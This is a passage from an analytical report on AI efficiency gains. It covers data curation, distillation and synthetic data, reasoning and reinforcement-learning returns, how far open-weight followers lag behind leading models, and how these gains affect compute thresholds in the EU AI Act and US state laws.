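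The definition of "best" made a large difference. The study's core measure was average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with the most successful classifier, which selected text like instruction-and-answer examples and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The score was 35.7 when the classifier selected text like Wikipedia. Many of the tasks are questions, so the result supports Millidge's view that data helps most when it resembles the tasks.

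Li and colleagues call the final corpus DCLM-Baseline. The table compares 7-billion-parameter models, the first four of which they trained themselves.

| Training data | Tokens | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 |
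| Meta's own data (Llama 2) | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8 |

Models trained on DCLM-Baseline outperform models trained on twice as many tokens from FineWeb-Edu, which is also a carefully filtered corpus. Data selection alone therefore more than doubled training efficiency.

The study's larger figures need more careful interpretation. Its model trained on 0.28 trillion tokens used a seventh of Llama 2's compute and scored five points higher on MMLU, but slightly lower on the core tasks and 2.3 points lower on the full set of 53. A longer run used 6.6 times less compute than Llama 3 8B and came close to it on all three measures without matching it. Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, a point at which extra tokens bring little improvement. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss for each of these two runs, and compute-optimal runs that reached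 the same losses would differ in compute by only about 2.5x. Much of the 6.6x difference therefore reflects Meta's decision to train a small model for a very long time.

Small experiments seem to identify the better datasets. Across ten curation methods, the correlation with results at 7 billion parameters was 0.84 for results at 412 million and 0.98 for results at 2.8 billion. These figures support the ranking of datasets, but the size of the gain could still change with scale. Leaked test questions don't appear to explain the scores, since removing text that overlapped with MMLU didn't lower the MMLU result.

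The gains from separate curation methods can also overlap, so multiplying them would overstate their combined effect. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources to C4, an older web corpus, raised the core score of models trained on it by 2.2 points, but adding them to DCLM-Baseline lowered the score by 1.2 points.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Filtering selects from existing text, whereas distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Ordinary text shows a model only the next token, while a teacher can provide probabilities for every possible token, or a worked answer that explains each step. The student gets more information from each token, so it needs less compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

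If a teacher model takes 100 units of compute to train and a student distilled from it takes 3, counting only the student's compute gives a 33x gain at nearly the same performance. But the developer used 103 units in total to get the student. If ten such students share one teacher, each accounts for 13 units and the gain is 7.7x. Compute databases usually leave out the teacher, so studies that use them wrongly attribute its contribution to better methods. Hidden distillation is unlikely to explain all of the measured gains, though, because studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, according to Epoch AI.

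Since imitation alone doesn't raise the highest level of capability, a student needs something extra to get beyond its teacher, such as more original text, more training or a way to check answers. Synthetic data can be part of such a mix. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested this with rewrites, in which a model turns a web page into a tutorial, a table, a set of questions and answers or a mathematical explanation. They include the cost of the rewriting in the budget:

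C = 6ND + 4MRD

M is the number of parameters in the rewriting model, and R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The rewriter uses about 2M operations to read each original token and another 2M to write each new one. With a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters and a student model a tenth of that size, producing a rewritten token takes almost seven times as much compute as training on it. For a student with 22 billion parameters, it takes 5% as much. The best share of rewrites therefore rises with the amount of compute available, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to an estimated 32% at 10^22.

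At 10^22 FLOP, the student trained with 32% rewrites predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text. Its average loss was 0.983 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 0.972 for the rewriter and 1.061 for a student trained on natural text alone. The student's budget excludes the compute used to train the rewriter, about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eleven times that budget.

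A second experiment largely removes this objection. Roberts and colleagues started with 5 billion tokens of natural text and paired each student with a rewriter of the same size, pre-trained on a single pass over that text. A stronger model contributed only 1,000 example rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, students trained on a mixture that included rewrites did better than the best students trained only on repeated natural text. Synthetic data can thus improve training on a limited corpus with little help from a stronger model.

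It is less clear how far synthetic data can make up for a limited supply of real text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports results for models with 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens of real text. With 32 rewrites of each document, simple rephrasing was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text, and the best method tested was equivalent to 1.80 times as much. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports larger gains in compute, with training 2.7 times faster than on an earlier synthetic dataset and up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data.

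### Can data keep improving?

If better data drove much of past progress, future progress depends on finding more of it. DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the text Li and colleagues started with, while a compute-optimal run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion. A developer using only text of that quality from that source would have to train on it nearly five times. In the 5-billion-token experiment, models trained only on repeated natural text began to overfit when training lasted more than three passes. That corpus was tiny for the models' size, so it may be possible to repeat a larger one more times before overfitting begins.

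Larger models cannot make up for missing data indefinitely. In the Chinchilla formula, even a model with infinitely many parameters still has the data term B/D^b in its loss. Compared with a compute-optimal run, it could reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

which is about 7 with the corrected constants. Patel uses a version of this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person meets around 200 million words' worth of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so no increase in model size could close the gap. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data. In his account, developers have instead bought demonstrations skill by skill, with hundreds of experts for each, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. If so, each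 new skill will keep costing money and time.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data shortages already reduce the returns to larger pre-training runs. But it argues that the quantity of data would matter little once AI systems automate AI research and improve their own methods without much more hardware. It gives two reasons: software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

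Data quality is a harder problem for this argument. Filtering and expert demonstrations bring training data closer to the level of the best human work. Beyond that level there are no human examples to copy, so AI systems would have to create better ones themselves, by thinking for longer or by building tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought expects this to slow progress, and adds that AI systems would at first understand their own inventions poorly because no large human literature would explain them. It would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time an intelligence explosion takes. It reasons that running out of human work to learn from makes every later step harder by about the same amount, so if each step would otherwise have been faster than the last, it still would be.

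The equal handicap is an assumption, and if good examples become harder to create as models improve, the handicap will grow with each step and progress might not accelerate. Forethought notes that data in many areas has already come close to the human level, and that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the handicap is probably small. But developers were also spending far more compute on reinforcement learning at the time, which could have hidden a slowdown. Small-scale experiments provide some evidence of diminishing returns. When Roberts and colleagues repeated their work with DCLM text instead of FineWeb-Edu, rewriting still helped, but by less.

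## Gains from post-training and longer reasoning

Developers can raise a pre-trained model's scores by training it further or by letting it work longer on each question. The efficiency gain from either method is the factor by which pre-training compute would have had to grow to reach the same score without it.

### The first survey of gains

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published techniques, sorting the techniques into five groups: tools such as web browsers, prompts, scaffolding (programs that pass work between copies of a model), ways of choosing among several solutions, and better fine-tuning data. Prompts and scaffolding need no training, so the survey covers more than post-training in the strict sense.

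Davidson and colleagues surveyed existing results and ran no new experiments. For each technique, they looked for a small model that used it and outscored a larger model without it. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model generated 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy selected the most promising one. This method outscored the 175-billion-parameter version, which by their estimate took 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26x.

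| Technique | Gain | One-time compute, as a share of pre-training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20x on facts, maths and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step) | about 9x on some tests | none | up to 10x |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | over 26x on a maths test | 0.05% | 200x |
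| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | about 5x on easier tests, over 67x on hard maths | 10% | unchanged |
| Instruction training with human feedback | over 3,900x at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at 5x to 30x on relevant benchmarks, but the individual figures are rough. The 9x estimate for chain of thought comes from Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters but was trained on only 780 billion tokens, far too few for its size, which made the technique look more effective. A second estimate, from other models and mostly less mathematical tests, was only 1.2x to 2x on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the ratio was not meaningful.

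Gains also look very large on tests where extra compute helps little. If scores rise by s points for each tenfold increase in compute, a technique that adds p points has a gain of

10^(p/s)

A 20-point gain is then equivalent to 10x more training compute on a test where s is 20, but 100x more where s is 10. For an agent program that added 39 points on a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues estimated s at 15 from only two models, which implies a 400x gain. A similar straight-line fit gave 1,200,000x on a hard maths test for fine-tuning on scientific papers combined with a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these extrapolated figures as implausible.

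The gains probably don't multiply, either. Six techniques that DeepMind combined in its AlphaCode programming system gave about 6x in total.

### What the first reasoning models gained

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute a model without this training would need to match OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pre-training compute to OpenAI's GPT models and found the point where it reaches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, that point was at about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 probably started from. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

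They repeated the calculation on two sets of competition maths problems, MATH level 5 and a mock AIME exam, and for other pairs of models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they treated as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, gave similar results. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, centred around 10x.

The factor differs by task partly because of the arithmetic above, and partly because some tasks are easier to train for. Maths problems are easier than short stories, for example, because a program can check the answer to a maths problem, and a short story has no correct answer. Reasoning models did much better than other models on the mock AIME, but hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. They also led on a test of open-ended answers, so having checkable answers doesn't explain all of the variation. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's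 collection showed essentially no improvement, but benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, so the share of real tasks that don't improve could be higher.

The later GPT models on the reference curve used better methods, which makes the gain look too small, as in Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-20b. But o1 also uses far more compute to answer, and the benefit of that inflates the 9x estimate. The estimate also depends on GPT-4o's training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

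The larger gains are equivalent to training runs that nobody could have done. A 100x gain over Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4o is equivalent to a run of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, which would need over 110 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. This is one reason to take seriously the view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that reinforcement learning is among the changes "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". A 10x gain is easier to interpret, because a run with ten times GPT-4o's compute would have been about the size of Grok 3's.

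Nobody has measured how fast post-training improves from year to year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend, and lists only an informal figure of 3x a year from Anthropic, given without explanation. But a single large gain can distort the measured rate of software progress. If reasoning brought a 10x gain within a two-year study period, it would multiply the yearly rate by 3.2, raising a measured rate of 3x a year to about 9.5x, even though a similar gain might not follow.

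### How scores rise with reinforcement learning

Most reasoning training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then updates the parameters to make the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

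Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how the results improve with compute. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems, held back 1,000 of them for testing, and fitted the share of correct answers, R, to

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the share correct at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model has made 90% of the gain when compute reaches three times M and 99% at ten times M, so more of the same training after that adds almost nothing.

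In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the results of the second half. If the chips ran at 5–20% of their peak speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, the run used at most about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.2% of a 10^26 FLOP run. Frontier developers work at much larger scales, where the curve is untested.

One way a better method can move the curve is by reaching the same ceiling sooner. Khatri and colleagues achieved this by letting the chips that generate answers continue without waiting for the chips that update the model. They measured compute in GPU-hours, so part of the improvement comes from less idle time rather than fewer FLOP.

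Other methods raise the ceiling. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which disturbs the updates. Computing the last layer in 32-bit precision reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The older method would not reach a score of 0.55 with any amount of reinforcement learning, so the efficiency gain, C'/C, has no finite value at that score.

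As in the experiments on architectures, the gains overlapped. When Khatri and colleagues removed single improvements from their finished recipe, the change mainly affected speed and hardly moved the ceiling. In these tests, the 32-bit arithmetic made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one.

The best method can also depend on the amount of compute. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the performance it could eventually reach, and larger batches of problems had a similar effect. A developer who tested these changes only in short runs would have rejected them. Epoch AI cites the study's comparison of recipes as another case of improvement that depends on scale.

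The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the pre-trained model. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Pre-training and reinforcement learning therefore complement each other, and a gain measured on one base model may not apply to another. Most of the evidence comes from maths problems like those in the training set, although scores on a real AIME exam also rose.

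### Ord's argument that the cheap gains are ending

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published in November 2025 by the University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord, argues that reinforcement learning yields little for its compute and that most of the benefit comes from longer answers. Ord relied mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME exam, using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half as large a gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute.

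Later models fit Ord's rule, by which ten times as much reinforcement learning should have the same effect as using 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as much compute to answer. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score.

Ord then compares both with pre-training. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, estimated that a model needs 1,000 times more answering compute to match a hundredfold increase in training compute. Together the two rules mean that an r-fold increase in reinforcement learning is worth

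- r^(1/2) in answering compute
- r^(1/3) in pre-training compute

By this estimate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute helps only about as much as a 2.2-fold increase in pre-training compute, and matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord presents this last step as an educated guess. The low yield is unsurprising, because pre-training corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning typically gives one score for an answer of thousands of tokens.

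Poor returns from reinforcement learning didn't matter while it used little compute. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ten times as much would have raised the total by about a third. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity between the two, if the company's comparison refers to FLOP and not chip time. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before further gains required far more compute.

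Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* similarly concludes that once reasoning training makes up most of total training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, about 4x a year. By Ord's rule, increasing reinforcement learning compute 4x a year gives the same gain as increasing pre-training compute 1.6x a year.

Ord's claim about longer answers seems to conflict with the estimate by Ho and Berg, who use the same data but attribute about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to training and half to extended thinking. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. On Ord's trend for answering compute, that increase alone would add 9 to 14 percentage points on a maths exam. Ho and Berg count this gain towards training, whereas Ord compares the models at equal answer length and finds only a small difference. Ord's comparison isolates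 the effect of length better, but the older model could not have made good use of 30 times more tokens without the newer model's training, so part of the benefit of length is also due to training.

A stronger objection is that Ord's slopes describe particular recipes from OpenAI. Khatri and colleagues show that recipes differ in both how quickly scores rise and where they level off, and that a larger base model gains more from the same reinforcement learning. Researchers can therefore get higher scores from the same reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues' results also support Ord in one respect, because every fitted curve eventually flattens, while Ord's rule lets scores keep rising with each tenfold increase in compute.

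Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how longer answers affect costs. Ord expects future gains to depend mostly on more tokens per answer, which developers must pay for at every use. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* treats reasoning models as a continuation of earlier innovations, which generally did not shift much compute from development to serving users. Ord's comparison of o1 and o3 partly supports this view, since o3 reached the same score as o1 with a third of the tokens. Costs rise mainly for users who want the new highest score.

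The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best ECI score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. It kept rising at that rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the overall slowdown one might expect from Ord's argument had not appeared. But Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run, so it's unclear from its score whether reinforcement learning had become less productive.

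### One model, several levels of capability

AlphaCode is a measured example of inference compute replacing training compute. A 300-million-parameter version that wrote a million candidate programs per problem solved more problems than a 9-billion-parameter version that wrote a thousand. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. The smaller version used about a thirtieth as much compute per program, but because it wrote 1,000 times as many programs, it used roughly 33 times as much compute per problem.

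The compute-optimal model from the first section illustrates the same trade at the frontier. It has 0.9 trillion parameters (N), took 10^26 FLOP to train, and uses about 2N, or 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP, for each token it generates. Suppose it has had reasoning training, and that 1,000 times the answering compute is worth 100 times the training compute, so that a k-fold increase in answering compute is worth a k^(2/3)-fold increase in training compute. The last column shows how much training compute a similar model would need to do as well with 1,000-token answers.

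| Tokens per question | Answering compute (FLOP) | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 1,000,000 (ten attempts of 100,000) | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^28 |

The model's parameters are the same in every row. The exchange rate is the weak point, because it comes from older systems and may not hold over the whole range. Ord notes that performance on some tests levels off early, even with longer reasoning. The last row also requires a way to recognise the best of ten attempts, which is easy for a program with tests but hard for an essay. The calculation leaves out attention, so very long answers take more compute than the table shows.

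Whether longer answers save compute overall depends on how many the developer needs. Reaching the second row by training would take another 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model 2.2 times larger, whose short answers would each take 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP. Each long answer from the original model takes 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP more than that, so the larger model uses less compute overall only after about 26 billion questions. Someone with a thousand hard problems could instead use the third row for 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, about two millionths of the compute used in the original training run.

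Even an exact training compute figure, such as 10^26 FLOP, is therefore not enough to determine what a model can do. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o probably differ by less than 20% in training compute, but by about 9x in equivalent compute on science questions. Post-training alone can also improve a model from one version to the next. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 between versions, though most of the pre-training was unchanged. Gains like these also let GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with what was probably a smaller training run.

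Such a statement is testable only if it names the task, the post-training, the tools and the compute allowed per answer. On checkable problems, these choices can matter more than the uncertainty about training compute. Epoch AI's Confident estimates have a margin of a factor of three, while the first three rows of the table span a factor of 22. On creative writing, the same extra tokens may improve results very little. Davidson and colleagues warn that even a carefully specified test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better tools and prompts for it without changing its training compute.

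## Who benefits from efficiency gains, and what they do to compute thresholds

When a better method cuts the compute needed for a model, developers who couldn't afford that model can now train it, and those who could already afford it can train a better one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. On a graph of performance against compute, they are the horizontal and vertical distances between the old and new curves.

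Pilz and colleagues measure training investment in dollars, so their measure of efficiency reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

If a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, then as efficiency improves, the large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor is far beyond it. A capability can therefore spread widely while the large investor keeps its lead.

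### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25. The table shows their effective compute, relative to the methods both used at the start.

| Gain from new methods | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10x |
| 3x for both | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 10x |
| 10x for both | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10x |
| 6x for the leader, 3x for the follower | 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 20x |
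| 3x for the leader, 9x for the follower | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.3x |

An equal gain of 10x brings the follower to the leader's starting point, but the leader is then at 10^27. If methods improve 3x a year and neither developer buys more compute, the follower is always 2.1 years behind. If both also increase their compute 4x a year, the gap is still tenfold, but the delay shrinks to 11 months because everyone moves faster. In general, the delay in years is

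T = ln G/ln(g × h)

where G is the compute gap, g the yearly efficiency gain and h the yearly growth in compute.

The gap between developers widens if the efficiency gain grows with compute, as it did with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Given the exponents that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured, a tenfold difference in compute separates two Transformer developers as much as a 24-fold difference separates two LSTM developers.

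Pilz and colleagues expect real leaders to do better than in their simple model, partly because leaders raise their budgets faster than others do. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the leader's compute grows 5x a year and the follower's 3x, a tenfold gap becomes 28-fold in two years. Leading companies also keep more of their methods secret than they used to, and some design their own chips.

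A performance ceiling has the opposite effect, because it lets others catch up with the leader. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain. But a tiny advantage can still be valuable where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in algorithmic trading.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a convenient stand-in for followers because outsiders can test them, and many come from Chinese companies with limited compute. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from January to May 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11).

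The four-month lag between closed and open models depends on a lenient test. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months.

Other measures give similar results. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a lag of 4.4 months in METR's time horizons, as calculated by Mozilla, a nonprofit that campaigns for open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December 2026 and another, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind.

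The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two open models in mid-2026. On short tasks, the better one, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks with many steps, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar result in October 2026 for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

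It is unclear whether the general lag is shrinking. Mozilla calculates that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would close the gap in about a year. On the ECI, however, the lag has grown slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

Most of these figures probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although the companies that host open models may run them in a degraded form. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so those models have no scores.

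Someone who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU is 23 points below. Even so, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year.

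### Can a follower make up for a tenfold gap?

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether better methods can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Many Chinese and open-model companies are in roughly this position. For example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. As in the leader-and-follower table, an efficiency gain closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

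Ho doubts that followers invent better methods faster. A shortage of compute does push them to economise, and they lose less when a risky method fails than a company with much larger training runs would. But experiments also need compute, and leaders can pay researchers more. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

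Copying an advance is easier than inventing one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models. A follower who learned all of a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model.

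Training on a leader's outputs is the one method that clearly favours followers. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 into another model. Smaller models learn less well this way. On GPQA's science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Ho tentatively guesses that using leaders' models lets followers narrow the gap several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

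The measured lag gives a rough check on this guess. The best ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, and ten times the compute adds about ten points, so effective compute at the frontier has grown roughly 32x a year. At that pace, followers with a tenth of the compute and equal methods would be eight months behind. A six-month lag implies a gap of 5.7x, and a four-month lag implies 3.2x. Followers would then have made up a factor of two to three, which fits Ho's view. But if public benchmarks understate the lag by half, the true lag is about eight months and followers have made up nothing. The ten-point gain from ten times the compute is also uncertain, so this check is inconclusive.

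### The argument that small developers will converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage will shrink even if its compute keeps growing much faster than anyone else's. They start from a scaling law for compute-optimal training:

L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

L is the loss and C is effective compute. A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every training run, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. The leader starts with the same budget but raises it about 3.6x a year. Both get the same gains from better methods (2.8x a year) and cheaper hardware (1.4x a year).

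The difference in loss between the leader and the follower grows to about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much. By then both are close to the loss floor of 1.7, so the leader has little left to gain. The difference also shrinks if the ratio of their compute is fixed. By this formula, a leader at 10^26 FLOP and a follower at 10^25 differ by 0.043 in loss. If both become a thousand times more efficient, the difference falls to 0.015, although the leader still has ten times the effective compute.

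The argument depends on both developers training their models to predict text from the same fixed distribution, and on capability following from how well the models predict it. The paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may break this assumption, because they change what a model learns as well as how well it learns. It also accepts that models with very similar average loss can differ greatly in skill. For example, few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so learning to calculate barely lowers a model's average loss.

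A more basic disagreement is over how to measure an advantage. Measured by loss, a tenfold compute gap matters less as both models improve. On the ECI, it corresponds to about ten points at every level, as long as the fitted relationship holds. On METR's time horizons, the model with more compute can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long, so the difference in hours grows as models improve. If each extra hour of autonomous work is valuable, the models are not converging in the sense that matters to users.

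The paper's evidence for convergence is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has come close to the best score at any price. However, that compares the cost of using models, which a company can cut by distilling a large one. When the paper compares models by number of parameters, its rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looks constant or growing. A steady lag of several months on the ECI doesn't suggest convergence either.

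### Thresholds in law

If large developers reach dangerous capabilities first, governments can focus on those developers, and training compute is one way to identify them. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

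In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California kept the 10^26 threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26, and amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's.

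| Law | Threshold | Training that counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Training, with no explicit rule for later fine-tuning |
| California's act | 10^26 operations | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| New York's act | 10^26 operations | Close to California's definition |

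These rules cover more than the final pre-training run, so a published estimate based on 6ND may be too low for legal purposes. A model that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning reaches 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold. The total also depends on whether the developer counts the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, which California's wording seems to include. If the model trains once on a quarter of the answers it generates, generation accounts for 57% of the reinforcement-learning compute.

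Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

Compute counts largely miss distillation, even where the law includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. A teacher with 0.9 trillion active parameters uses about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, which is under 2% of the EU threshold. The teacher's training compute is counted toward the teacher rather than the distilled model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

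### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold. Once methods are ten times more efficient, a developer can reach the same capability with 10^26 FLOP, without exceeding the threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a tenfold gain takes ln 10/ln g years. The last column of the table applies the same rates to the EU threshold and shows the compute needed in October 2026 to match a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023, when negotiators agreed on that threshold.

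| Gain per year | Time until a 10x margin is gone | Compute needed to match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 4.9 years | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10x | 1 year | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

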